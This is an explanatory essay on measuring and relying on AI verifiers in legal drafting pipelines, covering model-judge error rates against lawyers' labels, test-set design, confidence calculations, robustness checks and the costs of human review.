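Few legal experiments measure each agent separately. *A Multi-Agent LLM Pipeline for Argument Mining on Legal Judgments*, Banihashemi's July 2026 thesis at the University of Bologna, does so for ten state aid judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The pipeline maps the court's arguments in steps: one agent finds the argumentative passages, the next separates premises from conclusions, two more classify the premises, and the last identifies which statements support or attack others.

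Banihashemi ran each later agent on correct input from human annotators, and also ran the whole pipeline, where each later agent received the earlier agents' output, including any errors. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of an agent's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. The maximum score is 1.

| Task | Gemini, correct input | Gemini, full pipeline | Gemma, correct input | Gemma, full pipeline |
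|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise or conclusion | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Factual or legal premise | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Type of legal argument | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Links of support | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Google's commercial model Gemini and its open model Gemma separated premises from conclusions almost equally well when given correct input, but Gemma fell much further behind in the full pipeline. Its first agent found the argumentative passages with an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.89 for Gemini. A passage missed at this stage counts as an error at every later stage, so a check immediately after the first agent could prevent several errors at once.

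Such a check would do little to help Gemini identify the links. Even with correct input, it scored only 0.48 on support links and found none of the 21 attack links. A legal verifier has a similar task, since it must decide whether a premise supports a conclusion, but it usually judges one stated argument rather than having to find the few real links among many possible pairs.

The pipeline ends with a critic, an ordinary program that reports unused premises, unsupported conclusions and contradictory links in the map but doesn't send anything back for correction. It can't detect a wrong link that causes none of these faults, and Banihashemi doesn't report how many errors the critic found.

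### What "17 times more errors" means

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four team layouts on six tasks, none of them legal. They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, rather than counts of wrong answers.

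The difference in failed tasks was much smaller. Averaged over the tasks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and independent teams 37.0%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. The extra-work measure also didn't significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the systems. The system joined the independent agents' outputs together without a verifier or vote.

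The type of task mattered more. On financial research, a coordinated team raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could investigate news, company filings and operations separately. A team that debated without a coordinator reached 60.9%, so a central check can't explain most of the gain. On planning tasks in Minecraft, a coordinated team lowered the success rate from a single agent's 56.8% to 28.2%. The team divided short sequences of actions into unnecessary jobs and used much of its budget on messages.

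Legal research with several separate questions may resemble the financial task, while a single argument in which each step depends on the last may be closer to the planning task. Nobody has tested that comparison, but it is a reason to test a proposed agent layout on the legal work it will do.

### When a failed check looks like a rejection

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each claimed proof, and all three had to approve it. They checked 12 attempts and approved none.

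In ten of the 12 cases, the call to Claude failed or returned nothing that the program could read, and the system stored the failure as a rejection. No proof could have passed in those cases, however good it was, so those rejections are not evidence of a strict panel. Because the runs finished normally, the operators saw no sign of a problem.

Withholding unchecked work is sensible, but the system should also record that the check failed and try again or alert someone. Banihashemi found a related fault while developing the legal pipeline. When a model provider limited the number of calls, some returned nothing, and the evaluation couldn't distinguish these failed calls from those in which the model had found nothing to label. A legal gate that recorded such failures as rejections would appear to have a high detection rate and block sound drafts for no legal reason.

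The proof system also gives some evidence for using different models. In three cases, Gemini approved a purported solution to the open problem and GPT-5.4 rejected it. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have reported all three as solutions. However, no expert judged the three attempts, and Xu and colleagues note that a second review by the same model might also have rejected them.

The rejected attempts caused a further problem. The system saved useful results in a library for later use, and 24 of the 93 saved results came from the verifiers' criticisms. One criticism had shown that a proof's own equation gave a different value from the one the proof claimed, and the system saved the corrected value as an established result. About 12% of the library's answers to later queries cited at least one result taken from a criticism, though Xu and colleagues didn't test whether this made later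 proofs worse.

The same could happen in a legal pipeline that keeps notes. A verifier might object that the daughter could cancel the car purchase only if her father had not deceived the dealer. If the system saved only the first half of that objection, a later agent would read that she could cancel.

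## Measuring how good a verifier is

A verifier's own verdicts don't reveal the errors it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the known problem patterns in an automated transaction service. In one set of data, it flagged nothing. Measuring a verifier requires comparing its verdicts with more trustworthy ones, which in law are usually labels from lawyers.

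### Building a test set

The most useful test material is the pipeline's own drafts, which the developer collects by running realistic questions through the pipeline and saving every draft before the gate acts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers that help train models, recommends measuring a verifier on the outputs of the model it will check, because the verifier's errors change as that model improves.

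Lawyers have to review some of the accepted drafts, since any false passes are among them. Suppose a verifier accepts 800 of 1,000 drafts and rejects 200. Lawyers review 100 from each group and find 5 faulty drafts among the accepted ones and 80 among the rejected ones. Dividing 5 by 85 gives a false pass rate of 6%, which is too low because the lawyers reviewed an eighth of the accepted drafts but half of the rejected ones. Scaling up to all 1,000 drafts gives about 40 faulty drafts among the accepted ones and 160 among the rejected ones, so the false pass rate is about 20%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends similar reweighting for models that label online content.

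Real drafts may contain too few examples of a rare but serious mistake, so the developer also needs to plant errors, for example by deleting the exception for daily necessities from an approved answer about the father's groceries. Planting can easily produce many errors of one type, but some will be too obvious and others harmless, as some of Verma's changed page numbers may have been. Lawyers should therefore check the planted errors too.

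Even realistic planted errors may not fully replace real ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), planted arithmetic errors covered nearly all the mistakes a model made naturally, but training on them didn't teach models to correct themselves. That experiment concerned training rather than testing, but it is a reason to report results for real and planted errors separately.

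The lawyers should label each draft without knowing the verifier's verdict, who wrote the draft, or whether it contains a planted error. At least two lawyers should label each draft independently before a third settles any disagreement, and the developer should keep the original labels. The labeling instructions must state which standard of correctness applies and allow the label "defensible either way" for open questions. The developer should not test the verifier on drafts used to improve its prompt.

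### Why an overall score hides false passes

Suppose the lawyers' review of those 1,000 drafts, scaled up, gives these results:

| Drafts | Number | Accepted | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite a source that doesn't exist | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% false passes |
| Cite a real source that doesn't support the claim | 60 | 15 | 45 | 25% false passes |
| Omit an exception or contrary authority | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% false passes |
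| Sound | 800 | 760 | 40 | 5% false alarms |

The verifier judges 920 drafts correctly, so its accuracy is 92%. But it accepts most drafts that omit an exception, and clients may be least able to notice those errors. The overall false pass rate of 20% is also misleading because it depends on the mix of errors. If the developer switched to a generator that never invented sources but otherwise made the same mistakes, the false pass rate would almost double, to 39%, even though the verifier handled each type of error exactly as before.

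In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), models checked pairs of sentences from a grammar test and agreed with the majority of human judges about 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more than a panel of five people did. A panel of models flagged only 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% were faulty. Even if every flag was right, the panel caught less than a third of the faulty pairs.

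High agreement can also hide a tendency to reject right answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge compared GPT-4o's answers about statutes with official answers and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. The published counts imply that it accepted about 3% of wrong answers but rejected 15% of right ones. If all the disagreements had instead been wrong answers that the judge accepted, the agreement rate would have been the same, but the judge would have accepted 42% of wrong answers.

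Researchers often report a correlation between a judge's scores and human scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for ranks. Neither changes if the judge adds 40 points to every score, although that could turn every fail into a pass.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* compares GPT-4o's marks with those of the official committee on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. Three models each wrote a judgment for the exam, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis when it marked them. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

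| Judgment written by | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for legal provisions | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The committee's and GPT-4o's totals have a Pearson correlation of 0.80, yet GPT-4o passed all three failing papers. A correlation from three papers means little, and this one is high mainly because both graders put Bielik last. The committee's scores for the best and worst papers differed by 29 points, compared with five for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave high marks for legal provisions even though Claude's judgment cited articles that don't exist. The committee admitted that the judgments had looked convincing at first glance, but it then read them closely.

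GPT-4o is an old model, and three papers can't establish its error rate. The committee apparently knew that models had written the papers, and the test included no sound papers to check for false alarms. Even so, the gap of 51 to 77 points is far too large to be ordinary variation in marking.

A correlation or ranking can be enough to compare generators, as many legal benchmarks do. *PLawBench* (2026) chose its judge by correlation with three legal experts, and *LexRubric* (2026) checked whether its judge and three experts ranked models similarly. A gate, however, must release or block each individual draft. The validation in *DLawBench* (2026) is closer to that task because ten legal experts checked the judges' verdicts on individual criteria.

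### Comparing judges with lawyers

Agreement percentages are hard to compare because some agreement occurs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each pass 90% of papers at random, they agree 82% of the time. If two real graders with the same pass rate agree 88% of the time, their kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

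*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) compared model judges with human reviewers on 45 solutions to German law cases. People wrote 15 of them alone and 15 with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers graded each solution blind on a 100-point scale, with 50 as the pass mark. The main judge, GPT-5.4 mini, used the same marking scheme and had a reference solution.

On the solutions that people had written, with or without AI, the judge's scores averaged only 0.01 points below the reviewers' because errors in both directions cancelled out. The typical difference was 10.8 points. On the solutions written entirely by models, the typical difference rose to 13.1 points, and kappa for the pass-or-fail decision fell from 0.60 to 0.40. This is a concern for legal pipelines, where the verifier reads drafts written by models, though 15 solutions are too few for a precise estimate.

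Nagl and colleagues also asked whether the judge could replace a human reviewer. For each of the five reviewers, they tested whether the judge's scores matched the other reviewers' scores at least as closely as that reviewer's did, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. GPT-5.4 mini met this standard for three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but for none on model-written solutions.

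Five other judges ranked the 12 tested systems in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4 mini, with Spearman correlations between 0.92 and 0.97, but judges differed in strictness. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 58% of the systems' solutions, while a large Qwen3.5 model passed 88% of the same solutions. Leniency can also depend on who wrote the solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave scores about 7 points higher than the reviewers did on people's solutions, but 18 points higher on models' solutions. A developer who measured Gemini's strictness on student papers would therefore underestimate how many weak model-written drafts it would pass in a pipeline.

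In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models draft Chinese appeal judgments, which DeepSeek-V3.2 scored from 0 to 5 in four categories. Four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The Spearman correlation between DeepSeek's scores and the experts' was 0.77 for the verdict, 0.71 for logical reasoning, 0.63 for applying the law and 0.45 for the facts. The agreement on the verdict is partly due to the scoring instructions, which require a zero when a draft affirms a judgment that the real court reversed, or reverses one that it affirmed. Yang and colleagues describe DeepSeek as a reliable judge, but they don't report how often it gave a high score to a draft that the experts considered poor.

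*Legal Research Bench* (2026) gives more useful figures for a gate. Three attorneys and three candidate AI judges decided whether 45 research answers met 341 criteria. GPT-5.4 became the benchmark's judge partly because its errors were balanced, with 5.6% false passes and 7.0% false alarms. These appear to be shares of all the criteria. The published agreement figures suggest that between a third and two thirds of the criteria were not met, so GPT-5.4 probably passed about 9% to 15% of those. Balanced errors help keep a benchmark's average score accurate, but a law firm may prefer more false alarms if that means fewer false passes.

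### How much the human graders agreed

Human labels contain mistakes and reasonable disagreements. The next table gives agreement among the human graders wherever the studies measured it.

| Material | Human graders | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| German case solutions | Three blind reviewers per solution | Reliability of one reviewer 0.63, of three averaged 0.84 | Pearson 0.76 on people's work, 0.64 on models' work |
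| US legal research answers | Three attorneys | Kappa 0.64 with the majority | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority |
| Questions about statutes | Two researchers, apparently without legal training | Kappa 0.88 | 88.3% agreement |
| Chinese appeal judgments | Four legal experts | Not reported for grading | Spearman 0.45 to 0.77 |
| Polish procurement judgments | Official committee | Not reported | All three failing papers passed |

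The reliability figures for the German solutions estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between solutions rather than differences between reviewers. The highest and lowest of the three scores differed by an average of 23.9 points. Nagl and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Hufeld in which 23 people graded 15 beginners' law exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on Germany's 18-point scale.

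The attorneys' kappa of 0.64 corresponds to 83.4% agreement with the majority. If the majority included each attorney's own vote, the three must have split on about half the criteria. The judges had a higher kappa, so they matched the majority at least as well as the attorneys did, but with so many split votes the majority is an uncertain standard.

Agreement among model judges can't replace agreement with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges and three people scored reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the model judges agreed with each other more than the people did (0.41 versus 0.09, where 0 means chance agreement). But each model judge's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33), so the model judges apparently shared a standard that the people didn't.

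The human figure of 0.09 understates how closely the three people agreed. Their scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale 87% to 91% of the time, and all three ranked the tested systems in the same order. Chance-corrected agreement can be low when most scores fall in a narrow range. A verifier test should therefore report the raw labels along with any coefficient, and give separate error rates for drafts on which the lawyers agreed and drafts on which they disagreed.

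### The Harvey and LangChain test

Lawyers are expensive, so some developers use a stronger model as the reference instead. Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues did this in a test published on 2 June 2026 as *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*. All seven authors work for Harvey, which sells legal AI, or LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents. Both companies benefit if cheap verification works.

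The tasks came from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which Harvey describes as more than 1,200 tasks with over 75,000 expert-written criteria. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task in which an agent reviews documents for a fictional $458 million acquisition and writes a memo. The memo has to meet 57 criteria covering nine legal issues.

Trivedy and colleagues had an agent running Kimi K2.6 complete 40 tasks on acquisitions, tax, start-up financing, and trusts and estates. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether the work met each of 2,348 criteria, and its verdicts served as the reference. Cheaper verifiers judged the same work, either one criterion at a time or with all of a task's criteria in a single call. The table shows how often two of these verifiers passed a criterion that Opus had failed.

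| Verifier | One criterion per call | All criteria in one call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, revised prompt | 9.5% | 14.2% |

Haiku passed almost half of what Opus had failed, which Trivedy and colleagues call the wrong failure mode for legal verification. Putting all the criteria in one call lowered every verifier's agreement with Opus, but it also reduced Haiku's false passes. A developer who measured only agreement would have missed that improvement.

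These figures compare Haiku's verdicts with Opus's, not with a lawyer's. The test recorded a false pass by Haiku if Opus wrongly failed a memo that Haiku rightly passed, and it recorded no error if both wrongly passed a memo. Haiku's real false pass rate could therefore be higher or lower than 48.4%, but such a large difference from Opus is a good reason not to use Haiku here without further testing.

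GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus on 95.7% of the criteria, and Trivedy and colleagues suggest that this may be a reasonable upper bound for agreement. GPT-5.5 may have been right in some of the roughly 100 disagreements, so the figure isn't an upper bound for correctness. It also doesn't measure the false pass rate. If Opus had failed 10% of the criteria, a verifier could agree with it 95.7% of the time and still pass 43% of the criteria it failed.

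Opus may also make mistakes that other models don't. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Opus with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on research and coding tasks outside law. On average, the models' sets of errors overlapped by only 16% for research and 21% for coding. Some verdicts treated partial evidence as enough to meet a criterion, and others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. If one of these models is the only reference, its mistakes are counted as correct answers.

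The revised DeepSeek prompt addressed the first of these faults by splitting each criterion into a checklist. Trivedy and colleagues developed the prompt by studying where DeepSeek disagreed with Opus, and they don't report testing it on a separate set of tasks. The improvement of just over one percentage point may therefore not carry over to new tasks.

LAB counts a task as complete only if the work meets every criterion, so small error rates add up. If a verifier had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing each criterion, a memo that met all 57 of its criteria would pass only 56% of the time. Meeting all 57 also wouldn't prove that the memo was sound because, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out, a judge can't apply a criterion that is missing from its list.

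The verifier also has to receive the whole document. When Vals AI ran LAB, it found that the judges needed to see tracked changes in Word files to assess contract edits, so it had to change how the software read the files. Checking the judges' verdicts against correct labels would have exposed this problem as a cluster of errors on one type of task, but comparing two models given the same incomplete text might have missed it.

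### Correcting a reported pass rate

If the verifier's error rates are known, the developer can estimate how many drafts are really sound. Let θ be the true share of sound drafts, a the share of sound drafts that the verifier accepts, and b its false pass rate. The observed pass rate p combines sound drafts that it rightly accepts with faulty ones that it wrongly accepts:

p = aθ + b(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

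θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. Suppose the verifier passes 60% of drafts, accepts 95% of sound ones and has a false pass rate of 30%. Then

θ = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46

So only about 46% of the drafts are sound, or about 462 out of 1,000. The verifier accepts 438 of those and 162 of the 538 faulty ones, for the observed total of 600. About 27% of the accepted drafts are therefore faulty.

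The accuracy of the 46% estimate depends on the accuracy of the estimates of a and b. If the 30% false pass rate was measured on 100 faulty drafts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 40%. Across that interval, the estimated share of sound drafts falls from about 52% to about 36%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other figures.

The correction becomes unstable when the verifier accepts sound and faulty drafts at similar rates, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If it accepts 70% of sound drafts and 60% of faulty ones, the correction divides by the difference, 0.10. A one-percentage-point error in the observed pass rate then changes the estimate by ten points.

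The correction also requires error rates that apply to the drafts being checked. Rajput and colleagues measured false pass rates of 12% and 55% for the same verifier with different generators. If the verifier passes 60% of all answers and accepts 95% of sound ones, the estimated share of sound answers is 58% at the first false pass rate and 12.5% at the second. A developer who replaces the generator therefore has to measure the verifier's error rates again before using the correction.

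### How many faulty drafts a test needs

A test with no false passes doesn't show that the false pass rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false passes among n independent faulty drafts is (1 − r)ⁿ. To support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when r is 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 299, so the test needs about 300 faulty drafts and no false passes. If the verifier accepts one, the developer needs 473 faulty drafts in total to support the same claim. When a test of n faulty drafts produces no false passes, the upper limit on the false-pass rate is approximately 3/n, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 drafts.

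Small tests provide much weaker evidence. Bose's verifier rejected both invented citations in its test, but its false pass rate could still be as high as 78%.

The 300 drafts must all be faulty. If a fifth of the generator's drafts are faulty, lawyers have to review about 1,500 to find that many. A claim about one type of error, such as missed exceptions, needs about 300 examples of that type. Avoiding this much review is the main practical reason for using planted errors, but a low miss rate on planted errors supports a claim about real ones only if the planted errors are equally hard to detect.

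The drafts must also be independent. Suppose a developer plants ten errors in each of 30 briefs, and the verifier's misses within a brief have a correlation of 0.2. The ten errors in each brief then count as about 3.6 independent errors under the formula Kohli used for judges, so the 300 errors count as about 107. If the verifier produces no false passes, the test shows only that its false-pass rate is likely below about 2.8%.

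*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with the same problem in reviews of scientific papers. Its confidence intervals come from repeatedly resampling whole papers, because comments on the same paper aren't independent. A legal test could resample whole matters, keeping all the drafts for one client together.

### Changes that should not affect the verdict

Robustness tests change something in a draft that has no legal significance and check whether the verdict changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes tests for layout, wording and length, along with changes that should reverse the verdict. Those reversals matter because a verifier that accepts everything gives perfectly stable verdicts. For correct advice that the daughter can't cancel her father's groceries, a set of tests might look like this:

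| Change | Example | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Add a paragraph about the father's shopping habits | Still accept |
| Order | Print Article 21 before Article 9 | Still accept |
| Style | Rewrite the advice in the style of a court judgment | Still accept |
| Authorship | Label the same advice as the work of a senior partner, a trainee or an AI | Still accept |
| Law-relevant fact | Change the groceries to a car, without changing the conclusion | Reject |

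The developer should run the same tests on faulty drafts. If a polished style makes the verifier accept advice it previously rejected, the change has created a false pass. Average accuracy could still stay the same, because a corrected false alarm on another draft would offset the new error.

Verdicts can also vary when the input stays the same. When Nagl and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini three times on the same model-written solutions, its scores had a typical spread of about 3.5 points. The developer should therefore repeat the original prompt as a baseline. If 4% of verdicts change on a repeat and 10% change after a rewrite in another style, the style probably accounts for only about six of those ten percentage points.

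Some evidence suggests that these tests matter in law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) added irrelevant descriptions of scenery to legal questions and removed the line breaks. In a small sample of OpenAI models, the changes affected the answers, sometimes in opposite directions for different models. The models were answering questions, not checking answers, so the result suggests a risk for verifiers but doesn't measure it.

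*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies a task closer to the verifier's. In its experiments, two advocates argue a legal dispute and a model decides who should win. The tests change the order of the arguments and examine whether their legal content or their rhetoric has more influence on the model's decision. A developer could run the same tests on a draft and the verifier's objections to it.

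Hiding the author's name prevents the verifier from relying on it directly. *Magis-Bench* (2026) hides names from the four models it uses to grade legal writing. The verifier may still favor a familiar style, so the developer should also compare its error rates on drafts by different models, using lawyers' labels to allow for real differences in quality. Someone may also deliberately write a draft to win the verifier's approval, so the test should include such drafts.

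Legal drafts are also hard to check because they often quote statements to refute them. A brief might repeat the other side's claim that a guardian can cancel any purchase and then explain why it is wrong under Article 9. A verifier that looks for false statements may reject the whole brief because it quotes that claim.

Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found this problem in a travel-planning system where one of three agents had instructions with the wrong destination. When the agents could read each other's messages, the hallucination rate measured by a judge rose from 28.9% to 55.4%, as if the error were spreading. Rodrigues then had three models separate each agent's own claims from its reports of what other agents said. The increase disappeared, because the other agents had mostly been pointing out the conflict.

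People had not yet checked those new labels, and a travel plan is much simpler than a brief. But a legal test set can easily include pairs of drafts that contain the same false statement, where one draft relies on it and the other refutes it. A good verifier should reject the first and accept the second.

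## Evidence needed before relying on machine-checked legal work

Whether a law firm can release the drafts a verifier accepts without a lawyer reading each one depends on how often the verifier fails, the type of work, the harm an error could do, and what a lawyer's review would add. Researchers who study how people use automation call the goal "appropriate reliance", which means using a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) applies the idea to New York's court rules and professional guidance on AI.

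### The argument for reliance

A firm can reasonably release drafts without a full human check if an automated verifier has accepted them and five premises hold. If any premise fails, the drafts may still be sound, but the verifier's approval is no longer a good enough reason to think so.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has defined the task | A written description of the question, documents, jurisdiction and standard of correctness | Users send the pipeline work outside that description |
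| The developer has tested the verifier on similar cases | Lawyers' blind labels on the pipeline's own drafts | The test drafts came from another generator or area of law, or were much shorter |
| The false pass rate is low enough for the harm at stake | An upper confidence limit for each serious type of error, below a maximum chosen in advance | A high or unmeasured rate for one serious type of error |
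| The verifier's errors are sufficiently independent of the generator's | Few false passes on the generator's natural errors, and a separate search for sources | Both overlook the same exception or rely on the same outdated text |
| Someone monitors performance after changes | Lawyers' review of randomly chosen accepted drafts, and a new test after each change | The model, prompt, database or law changed and nobody retested |

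Users can easily go beyond the defined task. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from many long ones. The lawyer's good experience with the summaries is weak evidence of how well the tool drafts arguments. Official approval may not help either. When the New York courts' technology division approves a tool, it confirms that the technology is safe to use but does not judge whether the tool suits any particular legal task.

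Williams also argues that statistical methods for document review don't carry over to generated text, because a draft isn't a sample from a fixed collection. This is true of a single draft, since a low average error rate can't prove that one brief is sound. But a firm that produces hundreds of similar briefs can measure how often its verifier accepts faulty ones.

If lawyers measured the false pass rate on the generator's own drafts, the rate already includes errors that the generator and verifier share. If the test used planted errors or another model's drafts, separate evidence is needed that the two err independently. The test can also miss shared errors if the lawyers who labelled the drafts saw only the articles that the pipeline had retrieved. In the case of the father's car, they could then miss Article 21, like the generator and verifier, and the test would count the bad advice as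 correctly accepted.

The final check has to come after the last edit, because late changes can introduce errors that an earlier check would miss. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* reports that lawyers at a Maryland firm researched their cases in Westlaw, then used an AI system to edit the briefs, which introduced errors. The law can also change while the software stays the same. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that models did well on established Indian contract principles, but their rate of confident errors reached 31.7% on newer statutory changes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act.

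Few buyers can gather all this evidence themselves. Williams found that New York's official guidance tells legal aid organisations to track their own error rates and tells lawyers to run their own pilots. The resulting tests are small, use different methods and usually stay private. Shared tests would spread the cost, but each firm would still need to check that its work resembles the test cases.

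### When human review is worth its cost

Let q be the share of released answers that are faulty, which depends on the error rates of both the generator and the verifier. Let s be the share of those faults that a human reviewer would catch and correct, L the average loss from a released fault, and c the cost of reviewing one answer. Review is worth its cost if

q × s × L > c

The left side is the expected loss that review prevents. The table applies the rule to two invented cases, using illustrative figures. In one, a company searches 2,000 old supplier contracts for automatic renewal clauses, and an error means paying for a cheap service slightly too long. In the other, a lawyer files a brief in court.

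| | Contract search, per contract | Court filing, per brief |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted results that are faulty (q) | 2% | 3% |
| Faults that review would catch (s) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss from one fault (L) | $150 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss that review prevents | $2.40 | $1,200 |
| Cost of review (c) | $12 | $600 |
| Decision | Release, and check a random sample | Review every brief |

If the verifier accepted all 2,000 search results, reviewing them would cost $24,000 and prevent $4,800 in losses. The search is also relatively easy to monitor because the set of contracts is fixed. A paralegal can estimate how many clauses the pipeline missed by reading a random sample that includes contracts in which it found nothing.

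The decision on the brief would change if the lawyer counted only a likely fine as the loss. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit ordered a lawyer who was representing herself to pay $1,000 for false citations from ChatGPT, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026). With L at $1,000, review would prevent an expected loss of $24 and wouldn't be worth $600.

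But a fine can be a small part of the damage. In *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, a judge struck out a self-represented litigant's objections because they misstated authorities, and refused to let him file a corrected version, according to The National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies*. The National Law Review also reports that in a Mississippi case with false citations on both sides, the judge cancelled the trial and barred two lawyers from the court for two years. L should include losses to clients, opponents and the court, who usually had no say in taking the risk.

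The firm also has to allow for uncertainty about q. Suppose a small test of the brief-writing pipeline suggests that q is 1% but can't rule out 4%. Review would prevent an expected loss of $400 if q is 1% and $1,600 if it is 4%. Until better tests narrow the range, a cautious firm should use 4% and review the briefs.

A single value of s can also mislead, because reviewers catch some errors much more easily than others. They can find most invented quotations by looking up each one, but they will seldom notice a missing precedent by reading only the brief. For missing precedents, s may be close to zero, so a quick read prevents little loss even when L is enormous. To find them, the firm would need to pay for a fresh search, which raises both s and c.

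### Who handles withheld cases

Abstention also leaves questions for someone else to answer, and the error rate among released answers doesn't measure whether anyone does. In an earlier example, a gate cut the error rate from 20% to 5% by withholding 200 of 1,000 answers. If lawyers then answer those 200 questions and get 5% of them wrong, all 1,000 people receive an answer and 50 of the answers are wrong. If nobody takes over, 200 people receive nothing, but the reported error rate is still 5%.

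A tenant with a court hearing on Friday could lose her home if she gets no answer, while a daughter asking about groceries may suffer little harm. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans receive insufficient help with 92% of their civil legal problems. For many of them, being told to consult a lawyer would not help.

A developer should find out how many cases lawyers can review before deciding how readily the gate withholds cases. If the gate withholds 200 cases a week and the lawyers can review 150, 500 cases will be waiting after ten weeks. The lawyers could clear the backlog by spending less time on each case, but they would probably catch fewer errors.

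### What human reviewers catch

Human reviewers can also have high false pass rates. In debt collection cases, US courts often issue default judgments, which grant the plaintiff's claim because the defendant never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines how the Superior Court of Los Angeles reviews requests for these judgments. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and check more than a dozen legal requirements. The court granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six that the researchers found had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as an expired time limit for suing.

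Worledge and colleagues then trained 66 law students to review such cases and gave them up to ten minutes for each. Some worked alone, while others used an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which recommended whether each requirement was satisfied and linked its reasons to passages in the case file. The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by about a quarter. Students using the assistant rejected nine of the 11 cases with the most serious defects, compared with eight for those who worked alone.

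The students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but on several requirements they followed a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. They were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, and two points less accurate on the seventh. These differences may be due to chance, so the experiment supports giving human reviewers an assistant more strongly than it supports having a person review the assistant's work.

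The links to the case file probably made it easier to disagree with the assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment outside law in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI output if correcting them took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated output automation bias. To check a legal citation, a lawyer may have to find and read a long decision, whereas accepting the verifier's verdict takes no work.

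A person with the final say can also let AI make good work worse. In a trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students wrote a legal memo without AI and then revised it with AI. The weaker memos improved, but students with strong memos often made them worse, the researchers write in *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* (The National Law Review). The AI was helping with revision, not verifying, but the result resembles a human reviewer approving a verifier's miscorrection.

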